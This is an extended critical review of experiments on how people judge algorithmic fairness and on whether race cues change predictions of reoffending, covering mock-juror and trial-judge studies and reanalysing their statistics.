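The survey had 28 such questions, combining seven versions of the accuracy information with four amounts of training data. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the two options with equal results. When the question gave no separate accuracies, they rated equality at the higher level as fairest. But when the separate accuracies differed by ten points, the model that preserved the gap got the highest average rating. In all four versions with a gap, this model scored significantly higher than equality at the average. Its lead over equality at the higher level was less certain, with p-values below 0.1 in three versions.

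This preference is strange because, in the example above, the model with 88% accuracy for both groups is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged changes against the original accuracies. Participants may also have rated the equal-accuracy model lower because they doubted that a joint model could reach 88% for Race B when a model built for that group reached only 78%.

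The amount of training data also seemed to matter. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, participants did not significantly prefer any of the three models. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, so that a shortage of data could not explain the gap, they rated the model that preserved the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a gap more readily when they attribute it to the difficulty of the task than to poor data. That is reasonable, but it again relies on one result being significant and the other not, and the model that preserved the gap had the highest average rating in both situations.

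The researchers showed participants the model's accuracy for each group instead of the base rate, the share of the group with cancer, because they thought base rates would confuse people. But accuracy can be a poor guide to base rates. If 5% of one group and 15% of the other have cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is 95% accurate for the first group and 85% accurate for the second, but detects no cases. Accepting a gap in accuracy is therefore different from accepting that one group has more false alarms because more of its members reoffend.

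The sample was also unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded many others for rushing, answering repeated questions inconsistently or giving nearly the same score to everything. That last rule would remove anyone who sincerely thought the models were equally fair. The remaining 85 were mostly young and well educated, and 52 of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also analysed the ratings as if different people had judged each option, although everyone judged all three, so the p-values could be too high or too low.

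Saxena and colleagues found that which group was ahead affected fairness ratings. Tong and colleagues deliberately didn't identify the groups, so their results don't show whether the same participants would accept 88% accuracy for white patients and 78% for Black patients. Judging by the loan studies, they might object more to that gap than to an equal gap favoring Black patients.

### Judging an algorithm, another person and oneself

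The loan officer in Saxena's scenario was a person, and people might react differently to an algorithm that disadvantages the same group. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) tested this with 179 people on Mechanical Turk. Everyone saw the same ten loan applicants, five men and five women with recognisably gendered names, and the same estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. The study attributed the estimates to a "credit analyst" for half the participants and to a "statistical model" for the other half.

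The researchers also varied who suffered from the mistakes. Four men and four women repaid their loans, but every participant saw four of these eight wrongly assessed as likely to default. The mistakes fell on two men and two women in the unbiased version, and on all four women in the biased version. After each estimate, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid and then rated the estimate's fairness on a five-point scale.

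At the end, participants rated the model's estimates 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's. The difference emerged only after they had seen a mistake. In the biased version, fairness ratings fell significantly further for the model than for the analyst after a first mistake, by 0.43 standard deviations. In the unbiased version, the model and the analyst did not differ significantly on any of the four qualities participants rated. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more harshly than a person for a biased mistake.

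Their figures are better evidence of a general penalty for the algorithm than of an extra penalty for bias. In the unbiased version the differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations, so the fairness penalty was at most about 0.3 larger in the biased version. With roughly 45 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of that comparison is also about 0.3. Participants could also learn little about bias from a single mistake. Someone who had seen one woman wrongly assessed did not yet know that no man would be, and about half of those in the unbiased version would also have seen a woman wrongly assessed first.

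The comments participants wrote after seeing all ten applicants fit the researchers' account somewhat better. Among the comments that both coders classified the same way, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. Two participants called the analyst fair after watching the analyst wrongly assess all four women who repaid. Because the bias always ran against women, the experiment does not show how people would react to an algorithm that disadvantaged men.

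Other studies have not found that people consistently judge algorithmic decisions more harshly than human ones. *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, found no overall difference in how fair people thought algorithmic and human decisions were. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than from a human.

People seem more ready to see bias in an algorithm than in themselves. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, as described in Callahan's *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (2024), participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively African American or white. The researchers then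 explained how a host's race can bias ratings like theirs, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced those ratings. Some participants saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Others saw their own ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, or saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

Participants saw more bias in ratings that they attributed to an algorithm, even when the ratings were their own. The same happened in later experiments on gender, age and attractiveness. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, a summary of the research by Morewedge, reports that the effect also held for Black participants and for women, and that it persisted when participants were offered a cash bonus for matching another participant's judgement of the same ratings.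 But participants thought that star ratings, a legitimate reason to prefer a listing, had influenced the algorithm and themselves about equally.

Participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in an algorithm's. Mok and colleagues found that people judged algorithms more harshly, but they compared algorithms with a professional analyst rather than another participant, and asked about fairness rather than the influence of bias, so the two results may be compatible. Celiktutan and colleagues argue that people judge themselves by their intentions, which they can recall as innocent, but judge algorithms and other people by their results. A parole officer could therefore call a risk score biased against Black defendants without noticing the same bias in their own decisions.

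In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they believed an algorithm had produced the ratings, and their corrections made the ratings less biased. But the researchers had told them which bias to look for. People without such a warning can miss bias altogether. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 people either a biased or an unbiased version of an algorithm's preselection of job applicants, and about 60% did not notice the bias.

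## Does showing race change people's predictions of reoffending?

Unlike fairness ratings, predictions of reoffending can show whether people are lenient or harsh towards a defendant. Dressel and Farid (2018) added a word giving the defendant's race to short descriptions and found no significant change in the accuracy or fairness of people's predictions. Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, also added photographs, and predictions of reoffending fell by 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The same team then had each person judge the same records with the defendant shown as Black and as white. This gives better evidence of an effect, but the effect was only about one percentage point, in favour of Black defendants.

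### One word in a short description

Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, drew 1,000 defendants at random from the Broward County records. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a paragraph giving each defendant's age, sex, current charge, adult convictions and juvenile charges, then predicted, "yes" or "no", whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years. The workers saw no risk scores. Each judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. One wave of 400 workers read descriptions such as "a male aged 24". Another wave of 400 read the same descriptions with race added, such as "a Black male aged 24".

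Twenty workers in each wave judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could take a majority vote. The figures in the table come from two reanalyses, *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) and *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018).

| | Race hidden | Race shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the majority vote** | 67.0% | 66.5% |
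| **Chance that the votes rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender** | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| **Average "yes" answers out of 20** | 10.2 | 10.4 |

COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the same defendants. Single workers did worse than the vote, at 62.3% on average with race hidden.

Even with race hidden, workers had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Mallari and colleagues recalculated the rates from single answers and found 46.7% for Black defendants and 31.1% for white defendants. The majority votes had a similar gap, with rates close to 40% and below 30%, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*. Chouldechova's formula would lead us to expect such a gap, because 57% of the Black defendants in the sample reoffended, compared with 37% of the white defendants. Tan and colleagues also found that workers relied most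 on the number of earlier offences, which is correlated with race. The experiment therefore tests whether showing race widens or narrows an existing gap.

Accuracy can miss changes in people's predictions. Suppose the word "Black" leads workers to say "yes" about ten more Black defendants, five who go on to reoffend and five who do not. Accuracy stays the same, although all ten have received a harsher prediction. Taking a majority vote can hide further changes. If 15 of 20 workers say "yes" with race hidden and 12 of 20 with race shown, the majority is still "yes" even though three people have changed their answer. The difference in accuracy is also uncertain. If showing race flipped the majority vote for a tenth of the defendants, the 95% interval for the half-point difference would extend about two points either way.

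Tan and colleagues turned the votes of 20 workers into a score out of ten, so one point stands for two workers. When race was shown, scores were 0.16 points lower for white defendants and 0.14 points higher for Black defendants and those of other races. That is 1.6 fewer predictions of reoffending per 100 for white defendants and 1.4 more for everyone else. These opposite shifts nearly cancel out in the overall average.

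This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers found the shift with a decision tree, which searches for the feature that best separates large differences from small ones. It will pick out some feature even in random data, and they report no significance test for the shift. Another table in the same paper points the other way. When race was shown, correct "no" predictions rose from 55% to 59% for Black defendants and fell from 75% to 68% for white defendants, which means fewer false alarms for Black defendants and more for white ones. The researchers don't reconcile the two results.

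Bansak treated the votes as probabilities, so that 16 "yes" answers out of 20 meant an 80% chance of reoffending, and compared them with who actually reoffended. The crowd was overconfident, with too many near-unanimous votes. Its probabilities seemed to match reality even less well when race was shown, though Bansak acknowledges that chance may have contributed. Recruitment could matter too, because Dressel and Farid recruited the Mechanical Turk workers for the two versions at different times, and the two groups may have differed.

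### A label, a photograph or both

Mallari and colleagues doubted that race made no difference and suspected that workers could overlook one small word in a block of text. They first repeated the version without race and got 61.7% accuracy, nearly the same as Dressel and Farid. For Study 1, they divided 1,600 workers among four versions of the profiles: no race, a race label, a photograph, or both a label and a photograph. They kept the 1,000 defendants, the 50 profiles per worker and the $5 bonus for reaching 65% accuracy, but raised the basic pay from $1.00 to $1.50 and removed the feedback after each answer.

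The researchers had no photographs of the defendants, so they used the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits made for research. They matched each defendant to a face by age, race and sex, and blurred the pictures slightly to make them look less professional. Workers learned only at the end that the faces belonged to other people.

The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. The last three columns cover women's answers only.

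| Profile shows | All workers | Men | Women | Women, on Black defendants | Women, on white defendants | Women, on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No race** | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.6 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| **Label** | 55.1 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 62.9 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| **Photo** | 54.8 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 62.7 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| **Label and photo** | 53.1 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 45.0 |

Only the version with both cues differed significantly from the rest. Mallari and colleagues expected racial cues to make predictions harsher, but predictions became more lenient. Compared with the version without race, "yes" answers fell by 2.6 points among women and 0.2 points among men. Among women, they fell by 4.1 points for Black defendants and 0.5 points for white defendants.

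The extra leniency changed the mix of errors. With both cues, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 48.6% to 44.7%, and the false negative rate rose from 28.3% to 30.0%. Among 100 Black defendants, of whom 57 reoffend, about two fewer would be wrongly predicted to reoffend and about one more reoffender would be missed. For white defendants, the false positive rate went from 37.8% to 38.2%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 10.8 points to 6.5. Accuracy for Black defendants, by contrast, only rose from 63.1% to 63.7%, so Dressel and Farid's main measure, accuracy, would have shown almost none of this change.

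It is odd that a photograph did nothing until a word confirmed it. Mallari and colleagues suggest that race can be hard to infer from a face alone. That may hold for some faces, but surely not for most, and a photograph ought then to have produced a good part of the effect. The racial gap in predictions makes the pattern look less odd. The error rates cover men and women together, and the share of "yes" answers follows from them. For Black defendants without a race cue, for example, it is

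0.57 × (1 − 0.283) + 0.43 × 0.486 = 0.618.

| Profile shows | "Yes" for Black defendants | "Yes" for white defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No race** | 61.8% | 47.0% | 14.8 points |
| **Label** | 61.8% | 47.4% | 14.4 points |
| **Photo** | 61.0% | 47.8% | 13.1 points |
| **Label and photo** | 59.1% | 46.7% | 12.4 points |

By this measure, the gap narrowed as race became more obvious. A label alone narrowed it very little, and a photograph alone narrowed it more than half as much as the two cues together. Most of the gap remained even with both cues, because it comes from the records.

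### Could the 1.6-point fall be chance?

Each version in Study 1 had 400 workers and 20,000 answers. As with the Maryland votes, the strength of the result depends on how similar each person's answers are to one another.

Mallari and colleagues compared the versions with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which produces a statistic, H, that grows as the groups move apart. With four groups, an H above 7.81 is significant at the 0.05 level, and they report 20.93. For yes-or-no answers H is almost exactly

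H = n × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where pᵢ is the share of "yes" answers in version i, p̄ is the average of the four shares, and n is the number of observations in each version. Here p̄ is 0.544, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.000243. Taking single answers as the observations gives

H = 20,000 × 0.000243 / 0.248 = 19.6.

Rounding in the published percentages can explain the difference from 20.93. The same recalculation gives 23.1 for women's answers (reported as 21.78) and 24.7 for women's answers about Black defendants (reported as 23.21). The researchers therefore appear to have treated each worker's 50 answers as independent.

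A sounder test would compare workers. If answers were independent, each worker's share of "yes" answers would vary by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The actual figure must be higher, because some people are more suspicious than others. Mallari and colleagues do not report it, so the table covers several possible values.

| Assumed standard deviation between workers | Implied correlation between two answers by one worker | H | 95% interval for the 1.6-point fall |
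|---|---|---|---|
| **7 points** | 0 | 19.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| **10 points** | 0.02 | 9.7 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| **15 points** | 0.07 | 4.3 | −0.5 to 3.7 |
| **23 points** | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 to 4.8 |

If the standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error of the difference is √(15²/400 + 15²/400) = 1.06 points. H stays above 7.81 only if the standard deviation is below about 11 points. A standard deviation of 15 points seems unremarkable. It would mean that about a third of workers said "yes" for fewer than 39% or more than 69% of their defendants. The last row uses the correlation assumed earlier for the votes on the Maryland pairs.

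Bansak shows that the accuracy of Dressel and Farid's workers ranged from 38% to 80%, but accuracy doesn't reveal how readily each worker answered "yes". Someone who always answered "yes" would be right about half the time, as would someone who always answered "no". Dressel and Farid's data are public, so anyone could measure how much the workers differed in how often they said "yes".

The change in the racial gap is a little more reliable, because a worker's general tendency to answer "yes" mostly cancels out when Black and white defendants are compared. Each worker judged about 27 Black and 19 white defendants. If the gap varies between workers only by chance, the standard error for a change in it is about 1.05 points. The 2.4-point narrowing with both cues then has an interval from 0.3 to 4.4, and the 1.7-point narrowing with a photograph alone has one from −0.4 to 3.7. Real differences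 between workers would widen both intervals. This is weak evidence that showing race favoured Black defendants.

Mallari and colleagues call the difference between men and women one of their strongest results. Like Saxena and colleagues with their loan applicants, they infer it from a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other. The fall among women was 2.4 points larger than among men, but the standard error of that difference is 2.1 points, given about 200 workers of each sex per version and a standard deviation of 15 points. The error rates for all workers also imply that men's "yes" answers about Black defendants fell by roughly one point, so men may not have ignored race.

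The evidence for the 4.1-point fall in women's predictions for Black defendants is stronger, with an interval from about 1 to 7 points at a correlation of 0.07. But the researchers found it by splitting the data by the worker's gender and then by the defendant's race, and the largest of several subgroup differences tends to exaggerate the true effect. Women's "yes" answers also fell by 3.0 points for Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants, although the researchers say the cues affected only Black defendants. That 3.0-point fall was not statistically significant, but the sample had only 93 such defendants, compared with 530 who were Black.

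### The same record as Black, as white and without race

In Study 1, the Black and white defendants had different criminal records, so a photograph might have changed how workers interpreted a certain kind of record. In Study 2, Mallari and colleagues removed this possibility by showing each of 1,600 records, half men's and half women's, in three versions: with a Black face and label, with a white face and label, and with no race. Another 1,600 workers, half of them women, each judged 20 records in all three versions, for a total of 60 profiles in a row. Each worker saw all 20 records once, in a randomly chosen version, before seeing any record again.

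| "Yes" answers | No race | Shown as Black | Shown as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All workers** | 53.4% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| **Men** | 52.2% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| **Women** | 54.8% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

Workers were one percentage point less likely to predict reoffending when a record showed a Black face and label than when the same record showed a white face and label. The false positive rate was 44.2% for records shown as Black and 45.3% for the same records shown as white.

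This estimate is much more precise than those from Study 1 because it compares each worker's answers with their own. Workers gave the same answer across versions 75% of the time on average. If a quarter of the answers differed between the Black and white versions, the standard error of the one-point difference would be √(0.25 / 32,000), or 0.28 points, and the interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points. Differences in how workers respond to race would widen the interval only slightly. The effect is therefore very probably real but tiny, a net change of one answer per 100 profiles.

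The evidence about gender is again weaker than the researchers suggest. Women answered "yes" 1.3 percentage points less often when a record was shown as Black than when the same record was shown as white. For men, the gap was 0.5 points. The difference between these two gaps is 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 on the same assumptions. The gap in women's answers was statistically significant when the defendant was a woman (49.0% "yes" for records shown as Black, against 51.0% for those shown as white) but not when the defendant was a man (62.4% against 63.1%).

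Repeating the records may have weakened the effect, because workers who noticed a repeat may have kept their earlier answer. But the researchers did not mark where the repeats began, and only 50 of the 1,600 workers gave the same answers to all the repeats, so most were not simply copying their earlier answers.

### Why the version without race changed sides

Showing race seemed to make workers more lenient in Study 1 and harsher in Study 2. In Study 1, they answered "yes" more often for profiles without race than for profiles with a label and photograph. In Study 2, they answered "yes" less often for profiles without race than for either the Black or the white version.

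The version without race differed between the two studies. In Study 1 it was plain text, and the workers who read it never saw a face. In Study 2 the researchers replaced the photograph with a grey box reading "Image Unavailable" and mixed these profiles with others that showed faces. Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs may make workers think of defendants as people, and that this attitude could carry over to the next profile without a photograph. They also suggest that the icon itself may have changed how workers saw the defendant, because some might have taken it to mean that the police had no picture on file, which would imply a less serious history.

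Study 2 changed the mixing and the icon together, so its results can't separate their effects. Separating them would take four groups: workers who see only profiles without race and workers who see a mixture, each with and without the icon. The two studies also used different records. About a fifth of the defendants in Study 1 were women, compared with half in Study 2.

Chance in Study 1 probably explains part of the reversal. The label and photograph lowered predictions by 1.6 points in Study 1, while the average prediction across the Black and white versions in Study 2 was 1.1 points above the version without race. The two estimates therefore differ by 2.7 points. If workers' predictions in Study 1 had a standard deviation of 15 points, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. If the standard deviation was 23 points, the difference is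 1.6 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.

The icon and the mixing affect any claim about what showing race does to Black defendants. They don't affect the comparison between Black and white versions, since both had a label and a photograph in the same layout. In Study 2, Black defendants did one point better than white defendants with the same record and 0.6 points worse than they would have done with race hidden. The workers therefore seem lenient towards Black defendants when the Black face is compared with the white face, but harsh when it is compared with the empty icon.

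### What feedback may have taught the workers

The race label on its own may have had different effects in Dressel and Farid's data and in Study 1. By Tan and colleagues' scores, it widened the gap between white defendants and everyone else by about three points in Dressel and Farid's data, but narrowed the gap between white and Black defendants by 0.4 points in Study 1. Both figures have standard errors of about one point, and the three-point figure came from a search for large differences, so the contrast may not be real. If it is, a plausible reason is that Dressel and Farid told workers after every answer whether it was right, while Mallari and colleagues did not.

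A worker who sees race and judges 27 Black and 19 white defendants will learn from the feedback that about 15 of the Black defendants and 7 of the white defendants reoffended. The worker also earns a bonus of five times the basic pay for being right at least 65% of the time. The feedback and the bonus together could lead the worker to treat being Black as a reason to predict reoffending, even if they didn't believe that at the start. Without feedback, a worker has only their prior beliefs about race and crime, and perhaps a wish to avoid acting on them.

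In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues criticised the feedback for a different reason, arguing that it amounted to training and gave workers an unfair advantage over real judges, who seldom learn how their decisions turn out. They also noted that the task's advertisement was headed "Predicting Crime", which might have attracted people who knew something about the subject.

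Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the effect of feedback directly. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people and gave feedback to a randomly chosen group of these people. When people predicted whether Broward County defendants would be arrested again for any crime, they were right 64% of the time with feedback, counting only their last ten answers, and 62% without it. When they predicted arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had, accuracy was 83% with feedback and 60% without. People without feedback kept predicting far too many violent crime arrests, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare these were.

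Feedback can therefore change predictions much more than any race cue did in these experiments. Lin and colleagues did not vary whether people saw race, and Mallari and colleagues gave no feedback in the studies where they varied it, so neither team could tell whether people learn from feedback to use race. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning workers both to see race or not and to get feedback or not.

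## Why might a more visible race cue lead to leniency, harshness or no change?

At least four explanations could account for how people react to a race cue. They may not notice it, it may bring a stereotype to mind, it may remind them to avoid prejudice, or, if it is a photograph, it may make the defendant seem more human. The most useful experiments come from research on judges and on mock jurors, who read or watch a summary of a trial and give their own verdict. They suggest that white jurors treat Black and white defendants more alike when a trial raises the subject of race. But a race label on a screen does not necessarily raise that subject, so this finding can't by itself explain the small shift towards leniency that Mallari and colleagues found with labels and photographs.

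### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Effect of showing race | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| **Inattention** | None if people miss the cue | When the cue is hard to miss |
| **Stereotype** | Harsher judgements of Black defendants | For crimes that people associate with Black offenders |
| **Norm against prejudice** | A smaller racial gap, or leniency towards Black defendants | When people realise that race is at issue and want to avoid prejudice |
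| **Humanising** | More lenient judgements of defendants of every race | With photographs, not with labels |

A stereotype and a norm can affect the same person. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's theory of *aversive racism* holds that many white Americans believe in equality but also have unacknowledged negative associations with Black people. They guard against these associations when something reminds them of prejudice, but otherwise the associations can influence what they do.

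*How Much Do We Really Know about Race and Juries?* (Sommers and Ellsworth, 2003) describes a telephone experiment by Gaertner and Dovidio. A caller whose accent revealed his race pretended to be a stranded motorist who had dialled a wrong number with his last coin, and asked the person who answered to phone a tow truck. White members of a liberal party who heard the whole request helped the Black caller more often than the white one. But many people hung up before the caller had asked for help, and they did so more often when he was Black.

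Correcting for a bias is difficult because people don't know how large it is. Suppose a stereotype leads someone to put a Black defendant's risk at 60% and an otherwise identical white defendant's at 55%. If she suspects this, lowering the first figure by five points would close the gap, but lowering it by eight would make her more lenient towards the Black defendant. So an experiment that finds no gap can't show whether people were unbiased or corrected for a bias.

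### Trials that raise the subject of race

In the first study in *Race in the Courtroom* (Sommers and Ellsworth, 2000), 33 white and 29 Black students read about five crimes with racial overtones, such as an arson attack on a church. White students rated Black and white defendants about equally guilty. Black students gave white defendants an average guilt rating of 5.69 out of 7 and Black defendants 4.48. The researchers suspected that the racial content of the cases had made the white students wary.

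To test this, they recruited 156 white and 55 Black adult travellers at airport gates. Each read one summary of a case in which a man had slapped his girlfriend in a bar. The top of the page listed each person's race, and the two were always of different races. In half of the summaries, the girlfriend testified that he had shouted at her for talking that way about "a man" in front of his friends. In the other half, he had said "a White man" or "a Black man", depending on his own race. Adding that word raised participants' average rating of how much the incident was a racial conflict from 2.02 to 3.59 out of 9.

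When the defendant mentioned race, white jurors rated the white defendant's guilt at 6.83 out of 9 and the Black defendant's at 6.50, which was not a significant difference. When the defendant did not mention race, they rated the Black defendant as guiltier and more violent than the white defendant and recommended a longer sentence for him. They were also more willing to agree that he would be arrested for a similar crime again, a judgement much like the predictions of reoffending in the Broward County experiments.

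Among white jurors, 87% voted to convict the Black defendant when he did not mention race, compared with 73% when he did. With about 39 white jurors for each version, the 95% interval for this 14-point difference runs from roughly −3 to +31, so it is weak evidence on its own. More persuasively, Sommers and Ellsworth found that the effect of the defendant's race depended on both the wording and the juror's race (p < 0.04 for guilt and p < 0.005 for sentences). This shows only that the wording changed the racial gap differently for white and Black jurors.

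Black jurors were more lenient towards the Black defendant in both versions. They may not have needed a reminder about race. When asked whether a defendant's race affects how the legal system treats the defendant, they gave an average answer of 6.9 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for white jurors. Jurors who believe this may doubt the police evidence against a Black defendant or demand stronger proof before convicting. Either response would produce leniency even if the jurors weren't worried about seeming prejudiced. The racial mix of a sample can therefore affect whether a race cue appears to make people more lenient or harsher.

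Sommers and Ellsworth repeated the test with white jurors in 2001, using a case about a fight between two high school basketball teammates. When an assistant coach testified that there had been racial tension in the locker room, the defendant's race made no significant difference. When the coach described only social tension, 90% of jurors voted to convict the Black defendant, compared with 70% for the white defendant.

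### How well the finding has held up

That 20-point gap is much larger than the average in this field. Researchers often compare studies using *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For conviction rates, d is approximately

ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π.

The odds of conviction were 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the Black defendant and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the white defendant, which gives d = 0.74. By contrast, in *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005) found that jurors convicted defendants of another race only slightly more often than defendants of their own (d = 0.09, equivalent to a conviction rate rising from 70% to about 73%). For sentences, d was 0.18. Hunt (2015) reports in *Race, Ethnicity, and Culture in Jury Decision Making* that both effects were stronger among Black participants than among white ones.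 Hunt also describes a 2014 meta-analysis by Devine and Caughlin, which found no significant difference in how white jurors judged Black and white defendants, while Black jurors were harsher on white defendants than on Black ones (d = 0.26).

Hunt warns that these averages combine conditions designed to increase bias with others designed to reduce it, which could explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it. Averaging a 20-point gap in conviction rates with no gap leaves a 10-point gap, and the difference between rates of 80% and 70% is still a d of 0.30. The basketball case probably produced an unusually large effect, or chance inflated it.

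Other experiments have tested whether raising the subject of race reduces the gap. *'Race Salience' in Juror Decision-making* (Sommers and Ellsworth, 2009) reviews several. In England and Wales, Thomas and Balmer found that the defendant's race affected white jurors when an assault had no racial motive, but found no such bias when the motive was racial. *Reducing White Juror Bias* (Cohn, Bucolo and colleagues, 2009) showed white students a video about a Black driver who said he was escaping a threatening crowd. The students were less likely to convict him if he testified that the crowd had shouted racial slurs. Their scores on a measure of racist beliefs predicted their verdicts only when he did not mention slurs.

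The slurs also make it more believable that the driver was in danger, so the students may have been responding to stronger evidence of self-defence. Because every version had a Black defendant, the verdicts can't show whether a racial gap shrank or whether a white driver would have benefited just as much. The link with racist beliefs is better evidence than the verdicts that raising the subject of race reduces the influence of prejudice.

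Attempts to raise the subject in other ways have had mixed results. In a 2006 experiment by Sommers, questions about race during jury selection made both white and Black jurors less likely to think a Black defendant guilty before they deliberated, but did not affect their verdicts afterwards. In a study that Sommers and Ellsworth abandoned and never published, a defence lawyer accused the police of racism with little support from the facts, and white jurors remained just as biased. *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias* reports that a special jury instruction about bias had no significant effect on verdicts or sentences. But the researchers could not reproduce the usual racial bias in that sample, so the instruction had no measurable bias to reduce.

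The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that white mock jurors are less likely to treat Black and white defendants differently when the alleged crime involves racial conflict. Sommers worked on all three experiments that Hunt cites in support, although Thomas and Balmer's work in Britain was separate. Sommers and Ellsworth wrote in 2009 that little more was known than when they began. They also pointed out that every study so far had used mock jurors, and that nobody had shown the same effect in real trials.

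### Trial judges and two kinds of race cue

Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, tested 133 American judges with both hidden and open race cues. For the hidden cue, words flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds or less before a string of letters covered them. Half the judges saw words associated with Black Americans, such as "Harlem" and "gospel", and half saw unrelated words. All the judges then read about a 13-year-old shoplifter and a 16-year-old armed robber, without being told their race. They chose a penalty for each and predicted whether he would offend again.

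The words made no significant difference to any of these judgements. On a seven-point scale of severity, the shoplifter's average penalty was 2.34 after the words associated with Black Americans and 2.40 after the other words. Ratings of how likely he was to commit a similar crime were 2.58 and 2.36, respectively. Sandra Graham and Brian Lowery had earlier used the same words with police and parole officers, who judged young offenders more harshly after seeing the words associated with Black Americans.

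The judges also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair Black and white faces with good and bad words. Judges who were quicker to pair white faces with good words tended to give harsher penalties after the words associated with Black Americans, and judges with the opposite preference tended to give milder ones. These tendencies fell just short of statistical significance in both cases (p = 0.07 and 0.06). The test scores did not significantly predict how the words affected judgements about reoffending.

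Rachlinski and colleagues tested the open cue with Sommers and Ellsworth's basketball case, calling the defendant either "African American" or "Caucasian". The table shows how many judges would have convicted him. The researchers grouped the four Asian American judges with the white judges and the eleven Latino judges with the Black judges.

| Judges | Black defendant | White defendant |
|---|---|---|
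| **White group** | 33 of 45 (73%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |
| **Black group** | 9 of 18 (50%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |

The defendant's race affected the two groups of judges differently (p = 0.03). For the white group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 points in the Black defendant's favour to 11 points against him. This rules out a bias against him as large as the 20 points among white jurors in 2001, but not a smaller one.

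Rachlinski and colleagues believe that the white judges noticed the label and corrected for their biases. In a later show of hands, most of the judges said they had thought the study was about race, but the researchers did not compare these judges with the rest. The white judges may also have had little bias to correct, since the hidden words had no overall effect on the judges either. The difference between hidden and open cues cannot explain the results on its own, because the cases also differed in the crime, the defendant's age and the decision the judges made. In the basketball case, the victim's race changed along with the defendant's, so the judges could have been reacting to either.

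Judges could correct for bias only if they recognised that they might be biased. At another conference, 35 of 36 judges ranked themselves in the top half of attendees for avoiding racial prejudice.

### Seeing race is different from thinking about racism

Researchers use *salience* to mean both how visible a person's race is and how much a case makes race an issue. The next table separates the two meanings.

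| | Nothing makes race an issue | Something makes race an issue |
|---|---|---|
| **Race hidden** | A risk profile with no race label | The same profile, with a warning that arrest records may reflect racial bias |
| **Race shown** | A risk profile with a race label, or the bar case in which the man shouts about "a man" | The bar case in which he shouts about "a Black man" |

Experiments that add a race label to a risk profile compare the two cells on the left. The jury experiments compare the two cells in the bottom row. Everyone in the bar experiment knew the defendant's race, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people learn it. Sommers and Ellsworth describe mixing up these two comparisons as a common misconception about their work. Some researchers had told them of plans to study race salience by naming the defendant's race, or adding a photograph, in only one version. Neither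 design would test their hypothesis, which concerns racial issues in the trial.

Applying the jury result to race labels could even lead to the wrong prediction. White jurors were harsher on the Black defendant when they knew his race and nothing made it an issue, and most people who read a labelled risk profile are in the same situation. But the jury experiments had no version with race hidden, so they can't show whether knowing the defendant's race hurt the Black defendant or helped the white one. In the basketball case, the conviction rate was 90% for the Black defendant and 70% for the white one. If 80% of jurors would have convicted the player without knowing his race, then knowing it hurt the Black defendant and helped the white one equally. If 90% would have convicted him, knowing it only helped the white defendant.

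For some people, a label is enough to make race an issue. Most of the judges guessed what the study was about, although the label was their only explicit clue. Black jurors in the bar experiment tended to see the case as racially charged whenever the defendant was Black. Workers who see a label and a photograph on 50 profiles in a row might also guess the study's purpose, and a study could check this by asking them at the end.

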